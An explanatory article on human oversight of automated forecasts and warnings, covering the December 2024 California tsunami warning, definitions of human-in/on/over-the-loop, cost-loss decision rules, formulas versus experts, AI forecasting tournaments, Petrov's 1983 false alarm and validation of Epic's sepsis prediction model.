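# Human oversight of AI forecasts and warnings in high-consequence decisions

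## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Human oversight of an automated system means that people check, correct or stop what a computer produces, before or after it takes effect. "Human in the loop" usually refers to the strictest form, in which a person must approve every output before it takes effect. People were already supervising automatic controllers in 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulties operators faced. Oversight has drawn new attention because people now use forecasts and warnings from computer models to decide whether to evacuate a coast, stop trains, change a patient's treatment or shut down a plant.

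The definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), requires at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It covers both someone who approves a warning before it goes out and someone who watches a screen beside a cancel button. How much either can contribute depends on where they are in the process, so it helps to follow one warning from instrument to action.

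### One warning, from sensor to action

At 10:44 a.m. on 5 December 2024, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in northern California. The US National Weather Service issued a tsunami warning at 10:49 and cancelled it at 11:54, according to KALW's *The National Weather Service Tsunami Warning for California and Oregon was canceled* (2024). The warning covered about 500 miles of coast, but no destructive wave came. During that hour, schools in Pacifica and Arcata evacuated, the San Francisco Zoo sent its guests away, and BART, the Bay Area's rapid transit system, stopped its trains, according to *Cape Mendocino, California Tsunami, December 5, 2024* by NOAA, the weather service's parent agency. Associated Press' *Tsunami warning canceled after earthquake off California coast* (2024) gives an official figure of at least 5.3 million people under the warning in California.

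Six steps led from the shaking to the halted trains: measurement, estimate, forecast, alert threshold, message and protective action.

People choose where to put the instruments, but the instruments take the measurements without anyone handling individual readings. In the mid-2010s, the National Tsunami Warning Center in Palmer, Alaska, recorded data from about 650 seismic stations and kept two people on watch at all hours. Seismic waves travel about 100 times faster than tsunamis, according to NOAA's *Tsunami Warning Centers*, so information about an earthquake arrives well before information about any tsunami.

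A program then locates the earthquake and computes its size, and an analyst reviews the result. A person is directly in the loop here, but reviewed results can still differ. *M 7.0*, the US Geological Survey's page on the earthquake, lists magnitude 7.3 from the tsunami centers and 7.0 from the seismic networks, both labeled "reviewed". It also lists 6.0 from the earthquake early warning system, which is automatic and works mainly by hand-written rules. A difference of one full unit of magnitude is a factor of about 32 in energy.

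For the first message, scientists at the tsunami warning center have only the earthquake's estimated magnitude, location and depth, and they judge from these whether a tsunami is possible. Readings from tide gauges and deep-ocean buoys later confirm a wave or rule it out. If a wave is confirmed, NOAA feeds the readings into numerical models to refine later messages.

People set the alert threshold, the value at which a warning goes out, in advance. Under an old set of rules from 2004, the West Coast/Alaska Tsunami Warning Center extended its watch area one hour of tsunami travel time beyond the warned zone for earthquakes above magnitude 7.0 in its own region, and three hours for any above 7.5. Below the warning threshold, it issued information bulletins for earthquakes above 6.5. The three estimates of December 2024 would have had three different consequences under those rules, because 7.3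 is above the 7.0 line, 7.0 is exactly on it, and 6.0 is below all of the lines. An analyst who revises an estimate by a few tenths can therefore decide the outcome even when the threshold stays the same.

Duty scientists at the tsunami warning center then decide whether to send the message. UCAR's *Tsunami Warning Center Reference Guide*, a manual for people who run such centers, counts local officials and individuals as the last part of the warning system, since officials clear the beach and individuals leave it.

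### Why a forecast is not a decision

A forecast states what will happen, usually with a probability, but it doesn't determine what anyone should do about it. Suppose a precaution does harm C and would prevent harm L. On average, taking the precaution is better when the probability of the event exceeds C divided by L. If halting trains does 1 unit of harm and an accident does 50, a railway should halt them at any probability above 2%. Evacuating a hospital is more harmful relative to the event it guards against, because moving patients is dangerous. If evacuation does 1 unit of harm and a flood does 5, the hospital should wait until the probability passes 20%. A 10% forecast is therefore a reason to stop the trains but not to evacuate the hospital. The values for harm come from people's judgement of what matters, not from a forecasting model.

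A warning already contains a human judgement, because somebody chose the threshold. People make further judgements after it is issued. According to *U.S. Tsunami Warning System*, American centers send "threat messages" to other countries, whose national authorities decide which alerts, if any, to issue for their own coasts. In California, the National Tsunami Warning Center's *Public Tsunami Message Number 3* (2024) cancelled the warning but advised people to stay out of the hazard zones until local emergency officials said it was safe to return.

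A decision is high-consequence when the harm from a mistake is severe, hard to reverse, and falls on people who did not choose the risk. Automatic control of a building's heating meets none of these conditions, since anyone can correct a cold office within the hour. Deciding whether to issue a tsunami warning meets them, but the two possible mistakes are not equally harmful. People who evacuate for a false alarm lose a morning, whereas the harm from a missed warning can't be undone. This difference is a reason to warn even on thin evidence. It also means that an accuracy rate alone is little help in judging a system. A system that is right 99% of the time makes 10,000 mistakes in a million cases, and even a handful may be too many if each one is grave, according to the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026).

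### In, on and over the loop

Three arrangements of oversight differ in what can happen without a person's consent.

With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person approves it. In an example from the Spanish portal datos.gob.es, an AI system reads an application for social benefits, checks it against other records and drafts a decision, which an official validates and signs. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it or cancel its actions. For example, a bank's software blocks a suspicious transaction, and an analyst can reverse the block. With a human over the loop, which datos.gob.es calls "human in command", people set the rules and limits beforehand and review results afterwards, without intervening in individual cases. For example, an administration may let software rank its inspections while managers set the purpose and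 rules, audit the results and can suspend the whole system.

A single warning chain can have people both in the loop and over it. Tsunami duty scientists are in the loop because they approve each message, and the other people who set the thresholds they use are over it.

Sources define these labels differently. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), on autonomous weapons, separates "in" from "on" in much the same way, by whether the weapon needs a human command to fire, but its third category is "out of the loop", for weapons that need no human input. In the 2019 definitions of the European Union's expert group on AI, which *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, "in the loop" means that a person *can* intervene in every decision cycle. By that definition the bank analyst is in the loop, even though the block takes effect without the analyst. The group's "on the loop" covers intervention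 during the system's design as well as monitoring. The law firm Pinsent Masons, paraphrasing the same group, extends "in the loop" to every stage of the AI lifecycle. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, use the phrase only for review and approval before execution. An organisation that promises a human in the loop therefore commits itself to very little unless it also states whether the system can act without that person.

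A person whose approval is required may still be unable to improve the output. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort arrangements by how far the person's answer can change the result. They use the "oracle machine" from the theory of computation, a program that can send questions to an outside source at certain points, and treat the person as that source. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers leave different sets of possible results, not counting the option of halting everything.

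A route planner can involve its driver in three ways. In trivial monitoring, the program displays one route for the driver to take or leave. It makes no real query, so in mathematical terms it computes a function that does not depend on the driver. In endpoint action, the program displays several routes and the driver picks one. This single query at the end makes the program a many-one reduction of the task to the driver. In an involved interaction, the driver answers a series of questions, such as when they must arrive, who is coming and what they are bringing. The program recomputes after each answer and may end up advising the driver to take the train. This is a Turing reduction, which may consult the driver any number of times.

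The driver given a single route must consent before anything happens, so by the earlier definition the driver is *in* the loop. Chiodo and colleagues class this setup as human *on* the loop, because the driver can only stop it. Whichever label is used, it is worth distinguishing the power to stop an output from the power to change it. A duty scientist who can only release or withhold a computed warning has a veto, while one who can also revise the magnitude or redraw the stretch of coast has a say in what the warning contains.

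### Kinds of error

A false alarm is a warning that no event follows, and a miss is an event that arrives without a warning. If a center issues 20 warnings, destructive waves follow 5 of them, and one more destructive wave arrives without a warning, the center has 15 false alarms and 1 miss. A lower warning threshold would probably have caught the sixth wave but led to more false alarms. The count also depends on how the event is defined. The December 2024 warning was a false alarm if the event is a destructive tsunami, but the earthquake did generate a tsunami, and NOAA has a page on it.

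Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 200 events a 10% chance, about 20 should happen; if 50 do, the probabilities are too low. A well-calibrated forecaster can still lack skill. Where it rains one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Calibration is also hard to check for rare disasters, because collecting enough cases may take decades.

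Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system failed to flag. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions attributed to an AI system. They were much less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which people use it. The same paper gives the example of a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, a scene underrepresented in its training data. Shift is hard for a reviewer to notice because the output may look the same as usual. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand unusual cases over to a person, because many systems cannot reliably assess their own limits, and one that registers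 high uncertainty may have no way to pass the case on.

### What limits the reviewer

Time is the most obvious limit on human review, and earthquake early warning leaves only seconds. To issue a tsunami warning within five minutes of an earthquake, a center needs twelve evenly spread seismometers within 900 kilometres of the source, a distance the seismic waves cover in two minutes, according to UCAR. That leaves about three minutes to compute, review and send the warning. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *About Messages*, archived in 2017, gave 10 to 20 minutes as the time needed for a first bulletin, and said this is typically too slow to help with a local tsunami, which can reach shore within minutes.

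Approval can become a formality when reviewers have too little time. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for processes that are fully automatic except for a human rubber stamp. According to parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, a reviewer in such a process looks for only three to five seconds, and meaningful intervention requires enough time, training and support.

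The number of cases also limits how much time reviewers can spend on each one. If software produces 10,000 outputs a day and a proper check takes three minutes, checking them all takes 500 hours, or more than sixty people working full days. The organisation must then hire those people, shorten the check, or adopt a referral rule for which outputs go to a reviewer and which take effect directly. If it does none of these, reviewers can be too overloaded to oversee the software properly. In Poland, for example, the employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, and advisers had the authority to override it. EDPS reports that excessive workloads, thin training and unclear guidance kept them from using that authority effectively, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

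The value of human review also depends on whether the reviewer has information that the system lacks. A slower reviewer who has only the same numbers adds little. Bainbridge described this problem in automatic control, where designers install a controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. A seismologist, however, may know what kind of fault broke, which a magnitude rule does not include. In Temblor's *Anatomy of a tsunami warning*, the scientist Caplan-Auerbach judges that the December 2024 earthquake was probably not of the type to generate a tsunami, but immediately asks whether that would have justified telling people not to worry. A reviewer's extra knowledge may therefore be real but too weak to justify an override.

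Waiting brings more evidence. At 10:49 the center had to rely on seismic data because it could not have had sea-level readings in those first five minutes. Cancellations usually follow an evaluation of those readings. The person who cancels a warning an hour later is therefore in a much stronger position than the person who issued it, even if they are the same person.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for inserting a human without regard to such limits. The term comes from the old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers worry about what an algorithm cannot do, add a person to make up for it, and assume that the two will complement each other.

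### Learned models and hand-written rules

None of this requires artificial intelligence in the current sense. A learned model learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs. Other automatic systems follow instructions that a programmer wrote, such as "above magnitude 7.0, extend the watch by one hour". The tsunami thresholds of 2004 are written instructions, and the tsunami forecast models use the physics of water to compute how waves travel.

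Most findings about oversight apply to both hand-written rules and learned models, because they concern the reviewer's situation. Short time, a heavy caseload and a manager who dislikes overrides weaken a check wherever the output came from. EDPS deliberately covers both kinds of software. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare records from 2016 to 2019, used hand-written rules, and many employees passed its debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool, used by police in Durham, England, was a learned model, and officers frequently followed its risk ratings although they were free to disagree. The same failure occurred in both cases, though case histories cannot show how often reviewers miss errors. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, by John Zerilli and colleagues, argues that machine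 learning very probably has all the psychological pitfalls of earlier industrial automation. The paper inferred this from older systems; experiments such as the one with mammograms test it directly.

It is harder for a reviewer to find out why a learned model produced an output than why a written rule did. Anyone who can read the 2004 rules can see why an estimate of 6.0 would have produced no bulletin, and that the rules quoted here ignore the type of fault. A learned model may offer no such text, and its output is then opaque, meaning that its users cannot trace how it was reached from the data. Strictly speaking, distribution shift applies only to models that have training data. A written rule can fail in a similar way when circumstances differ from those its author had in mind, but the author can at least write those assumptions down. The reviewer of a learned model has to rely on tests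 instead, and judge whether the test conditions resembled today's.

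## Why have a person decide if the model forecasts better?

A reviewer who can change a forecast can make it worse. If a model is right more often than the person checking it, many of that person's changes will be mistakes, and the simplest way to improve the forecasts may be to remove the reviewer. By the 1950s, psychologists had evidence for this view from studies comparing experts with simple formulas.

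### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining facts about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement, while in statistical prediction a clerk enters them in a formula or table and reads off the answer. Meehl found about twenty studies that used both methods to predict outcomes such as success in training or on parole, and the experts were hardly ever more accurate.

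In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. The formulas were still more accurate when the experts had more experience or extra information, and the experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

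Many of these formulas were very simple. Researchers fitted some to past cases and chose the weights in others by hand. Their main advantage is consistency, since a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts and a person does not. Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 how much inconsistency reduces accuracy. He took the diagnoses that 29 clinical psychologists and trainees had made from the personality tests of 861 psychiatric patients, and fitted a formula to imitate each judge's diagnoses. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the judges they imitated, because they kept each judge's general policy and dropped the variation from case to case.

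These studies cover outcomes with many past cases. But a stretch of coast may have no destructive tsunami in its instrumental records, so nobody can use them to fit a formula or check an expert's forecasts. Even so, when a formula and an expert are equally accurate, the formula is the better choice wherever it is cheaper and faster.

### AI in forecasting tournaments

Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, have weakened one defence of human judgement, that formulas work only on narrow, repetitive questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal Cup in which hundreds of entrants forecast events such as the price of oil or the spread of an outbreak. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the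 winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that Cup.

A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. A separate series provides a better test. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points a question. In spring 2026, over 99 questions, Metaculus measured a professional lead of 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026)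 reports that the lead shrank to 0.26 points that summer, far too little to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

A second comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from them. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the old baseline among its caveats. The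 Metaculus series avoids relying on an old baseline because its professionals answer new questions each season.

Studies that test AI on questions with known answers are weaker evidence, because the answer can leak into the system's research. Metaculus distrusts them for this reason in *AI forecasting in 2026*, its review of earlier analyses. One such study put a language model slightly ahead of a human crowd, but only after the researchers applied a statistical correction to the model and not to the crowd.

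On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people. They are also much cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one company's AI takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. The tournaments did not test forecasts over several years or require the bots to interpret seismometer readings. But an organisation can no longer justify human review just by assuming that people forecast better.

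### One forecast, two decisions

Even with an excellent forecast, people still have to decide what to do, as in the earlier comparison of halting trains with evacuating a hospital. Under the cost-loss rule used there, a precaution is worth taking when the probability p of the event exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it would prevent. Above that threshold, the average loss without the precaution, p × L, is greater than C.

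Suppose a forecast gives a 1% chance of a destructive earthquake in the coming week, roughly the level of risk behind some of Japan's megaquake advisories. A railway can slow its trains for the week at a cost of $20,000, which would save $10 million if the earthquake came, so its cost-loss ratio (C/L) is 0.2%. A factory would have to shut down its furnaces at a cost of $300,000 to save the same amount, so its C/L is 3%. Without a precaution, each faces an average avoidable loss of $100,000 (1% of $10 million). The railway should therefore slow its trains and the factory should keep its furnaces running, even if both fully trust the forecast.

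The example also shows that a better forecast is useful when it changes a decision. A reviewer who correctly raised the estimate from 1% to 2% would change neither decision, but raising it to 4% would lead to the factory shutting down.

L covers only the loss that the precaution prevents, so estimating it means asking what would happen with and without the precaution. Forecasters call questions like "if we do this, how likely is that?" conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A year later, the experts quoted there still expected them to trail top superforecasters. Tournament results on ordinary questions therefore cannot show that an AI is equally good at estimating what a precaution would achieve.

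People need to choose how to value C and L, but they can often do so in advance. The railway could program its signals to slow the trains whenever the probability passes 0.2%. Its managers would then be over the loop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, the managers could keep control without approving any alerts. The argument from values supports having a person decide on the day only when C or L changes in ways the rule leaves out. A hospital can postpone most operations with little harm, but stopping one halfway through could kill the patient.

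### What the cost-loss rule leaves open

The person who pays C is often not the person who would suffer L. Suppose the railway would have to cover only $1 million of the $10 million loss, with passengers bearing the rest. Its own C/L would be 2%, so at a 1% risk it would save money on average by running the trains at full speed. If everyone's losses are counted, the ratio is still 0.2% and the trains should slow down. Software can apply either ratio, but a more accurate probability doesn't settle how much the railway should count its passengers' losses.

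Some losses are also hard to value in money. Governments put a monetary value on preventing a death when they assess safety rules, but people disagree about the figure and about whether money is the right measure. The rule also minimises the average cost over many decisions, but a town that a tsunami could destroy may have no later decisions to average over, so its residents may reasonably take precautions at a probability below C/L.

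Even someone who knows the odds may not know how much an outcome would matter to them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that a prediction cannot settle what it will mean to become the person who lives the predicted future, because the experience may change what that person values. Ji is mainly concerned with choices about work and the course of a life, but a patient considering preventive surgery faces the same difficulty. Even if a model estimates the risk of cancer well, the patient still has to judge what living with the operation would be like. This is a strong reason to leave the choice to the patient, but a weaker reason to have an official approve a tsunami warning, since the official cannot speak for everyone on the beach.

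False alarms may also lead some people to ignore later warnings. If people take precautions whenever a well-calibrated model forecasts a 1% chance of disaster, no disaster will follow about 99 times out of 100. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths and injuries where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms.

The cost-loss rule can include this effect. Let D be the damage that one false alarm does to later compliance. Acting then costs C plus (1 − p) × D on average, and the threshold rises from C/L to (C + D)/(L + D). If false alarms make train drivers slower to obey alerts, and the railway values that damage at $100,000 per false alarm, its threshold rises from 0.2% to about 1.2%, so the 1% forecast no longer justifies slowing the trains. Missed events can also damage trust, which would lower the threshold. Somebody has to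 estimate both effects, usually from little evidence.

### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known example of when a person should overrule a formula. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would disregard the formula's prediction, because a broken leg keeps almost everyone at home and is too rare for the formula to have included it.

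The example works because the fact is certain, its effect is nearly certain, and the formula has not already taken it into account. Much of what experts notice about a case does not meet all three conditions. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and that more of their corrections are wrong than right. The interview result from Grove and colleagues fits this conclusion, since an interview gives experts many impressions that seem to justify an exception.

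AI forecasters have weakened the argument further because they can read the news. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes a bot from the start-up Preseen that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The author works with Preseen, but the examples show that a bot can pick up unusual facts once somebody publishes them. Reviewers still have an advantage when they know facts that are unpublished or that the system doesn't take in. For example, a technician who knows that a colleague is repairing a seismometer has good reason to distrust a sudden jolt in its readings. This advantage is greatest over hand-written warning rules that use only a few measurements, and it shrinks whenever engineers connect the system to another source of information.

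### When a second opinion helps

Even a reviewer who is worse than the model can improve the result if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the model misses 10% of real events and raises a false alarm in 5% of quiet cases, while a reviewer working alone misses 20% and raises a false alarm in 10%. If their errors are independent and either can send a warning, together they miss only 2% of real events, but false alarms rise to 14.5% of quiet cases.

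If the reviewer has to approve each of the model's warnings, as with a human in the loop, false alarms fall to 0.5%, because both have to make the same mistake. Misses rise to 28%, because no warning goes out if either of them fails to recognise an event. Requiring approval is therefore a bad choice for tsunamis, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, but it may be a good one where the automatic response is itself dangerous.

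All these figures assume that the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's. A reviewer who looks at the model's output first and goes along with it, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment tended to do, repeats the model's errors and adds nothing.

Combining forecasts can improve them, but a second opinion has to be reasonably good as well as different. Metaculus found that in a spring 2026 tournament the best bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by around 2. Adding weaker bots then made the result worse. Wilson reports that in the summer the ten best bots together trailed by 0.26 points, and all 274 together by 12.08.

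It can also be hard to tell whether two opinions are separate. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from the language model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices that researchers had given it. Consulting both the model and the market would have meant counting one opinion twice. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten the market price given to them.

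Good Judgment argues that its forecasters judge for themselves. Before the US central bank's meeting in September 2025, they gave a 100% chance of an interest-rate cut, while markets were in the low 90s and an AI was at times below 90%. The bank did cut rates, but one outcome can't show whether 100% or 90% was the better estimate. Human forecasters are becoming less independent of AI because many now use it for research. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic told Hindustan Times that he treats the company's AI like another professional.

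### Someone who can answer for the decision

When an authority orders people out of their homes, or fails to warn them, they can reasonably expect someone to explain why. A language model can write out reasons for its forecast. Unlike the model, an official can also resign, compensate people or promise to change the policy, whatever the law says about liability.

Having a professional approve an AI's output does not guarantee that the people affected can question and reshape the decision. Ji objects that research on human oversight usually concentrates on the professional who operates the system, when it should also examine whether the people affected can do this. A doctor might use an AI's advice with excellent judgement and still leave the patient no room to disagree.

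In 1986, Meehl gave a strong reply to ethical arguments for human judgement. He wrote that it is not sound ethical practice to use a less accurate method to forecast something important about a patient or a criminal when a more accurate one is available. If requiring human approval makes a warning system miss more tsunamis, the people who drown as a result have a more serious complaint than people who would have preferred a person to approve the warnings.

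An authority can often meet both demands. A named official can choose the threshold, publish the reasons for it and answer questions after each warning, while software sends the warnings. This may produce better accountability than having someone approve each warning on the day, because the official has time to think and real power over the outcome. Hallsworth notes in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that people's sense of responsibility weakens when they feel they have no control. A clerk who has three seconds to approve an output is in that position.

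### Petrov's alarm

A well-known case of a person overriding an automated warning occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Alarms in a Soviet command center south of Moscow indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The satellite warning system was automatic but did not use a modern machine-learning model. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarms false and reported a malfunction to his superiors. Soviet investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches. Hallsworth cites Petrov as an example of a supervisor who knew that instruments can be wrong.

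Petrov had information besides the alarm. He told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he expected a real American attack to begin with far more than five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Soviet ground radar had not confirmed the launches, although this was weak evidence at first because the radar could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon. Petrov also spoke of a gut feeling, and later described the decision as no better than a 50-50 guess.

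Even at those odds, the cost-loss rule favors Petrov's decision not to report an attack. Soviet retaliation would not have stopped missiles already in flight, so it would have prevented little of the loss from a real attack, while retaliating against a false alarm could have killed millions. But Petrov would not have ordered the launch himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

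Petrov's success proves that a person can use knowledge from outside an automatic system to catch an error the system missed, but it doesn't show how often people do this. An officer who recognised only one false alarm in ten would still have succeeded on one such night in ten. An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night, but would have been wrong in a real attack. To estimate how good reviewers are, researchers need a series of cases that includes true alarms and failures, rather than one that became famous because it ended well.

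His reasoning would also have failed in an earlier false alarm. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise made American warning computers display a large Soviet attack, and the number of missiles would have looked convincing. Officers found the mistake by checking the satellites and radars directly, which showed no missiles.

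## What are the risks of relying on an output nobody can explain?

The officers who exposed the false alarm of November 1979 could check the radars, so they did not need to know how the warning computers worked. A reviewer with no independent source to check has to judge the output itself, which is much harder when nobody can say how the system reached it. An output nobody can explain can still be right. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years, and could see that it relieved pain, before anyone worked out how. But some faults are easy to miss when nobody can explain an output, and the remedy depends on why they can't.

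### Three kinds of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three reasons why people cannot follow an algorithm, one of which is complexity. A large neural network passes its inputs through millions of learned numbers that mean nothing individually, so even its makers cannot explain in understandable terms how the data led to an output. They can replace the network with a simpler model, add an explanation afterwards, or test how the network behaves without trying to interpret its workings.

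Secrecy is a different obstacle, because the maker may understand the model but decline to publish it. Disclosure removes this obstacle, and independent testing can partly make up for a lack of disclosure. In late 2023 the US government finalised a rule that required makers of certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about how they had built, validated and maintained each predictive tool, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). The agency responsible, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), issued a final rule in October 2026 that drops the requirement from 28 December, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. ONC dropped it partly because developers reported that most clinicians did not engage with the information.

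Those reports point to Burrell's remaining reason: the user may lack the training to understand the disclosure. A nurse who has never worked with formulas can't use one that a statistician would find clear, even if it is printed in full. Training helps, and so does a colleague who can interpret the disclosure for the nurse. Clinicians' lack of interest is therefore a weak reason to end disclosure, since a hospital's analysts and outside researchers are best able to use it.

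### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, the body's extreme response to infection, plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of health-record software, released a machine-learning model that regularly gave each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the model was trained on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

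Epic's model was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score. A statistician with the weights could have worked through it by hand. It was opaque because Epic kept it proprietary, so outside researchers had to test it without being able to inspect it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular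 sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843, or about 12%, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it caught had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between the two AUCs to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong given its definition. But a model that performs well under that definition may only be detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

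Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this suspicion on 77,582 hospital stays. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded every score that came after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, it fell to 0.47, no better than chance. The model's inputs included antibiotics. An antibiotic order is a good predictor of a sepsis diagnosis, but the doctor who wrote the order learns nothing new from it.

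Part of the drop occurs because less information is available early in a stay. The score of a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's score fell further, as one would expect if it depended on the orders.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees and is much harder to understand than the first. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had also adopted a newer consensus definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The second version performed better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. Its AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 on scores from before clinicians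 showed signs of recognising sepsis. Most of its alerts are still false, and staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 of them to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

A weak model can also be useful if its alerts prompt someone to look. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of Epic's alerts in its emergency department. Patients whose doctors could see the alerts received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, so a hospital has to measure separately whether the alerts help patients.

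### Misleading scores and silent decline

A score from 0 to 100 may not match the actual risk, even though it looks like a percentage. The 2021 study found that the first Epic model was poorly calibrated. The second model's scores mean different things in different places, even though all four health systems had tuned it to their own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set its alert threshold at 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. At those thresholds, a score of 25 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, and a doctor who moved from one to the other could easily misread it.

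The match between score and risk can also change over time. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the first model's alerts around the arrival of COVID-19. The share of patients with alerts on an average day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained about them.

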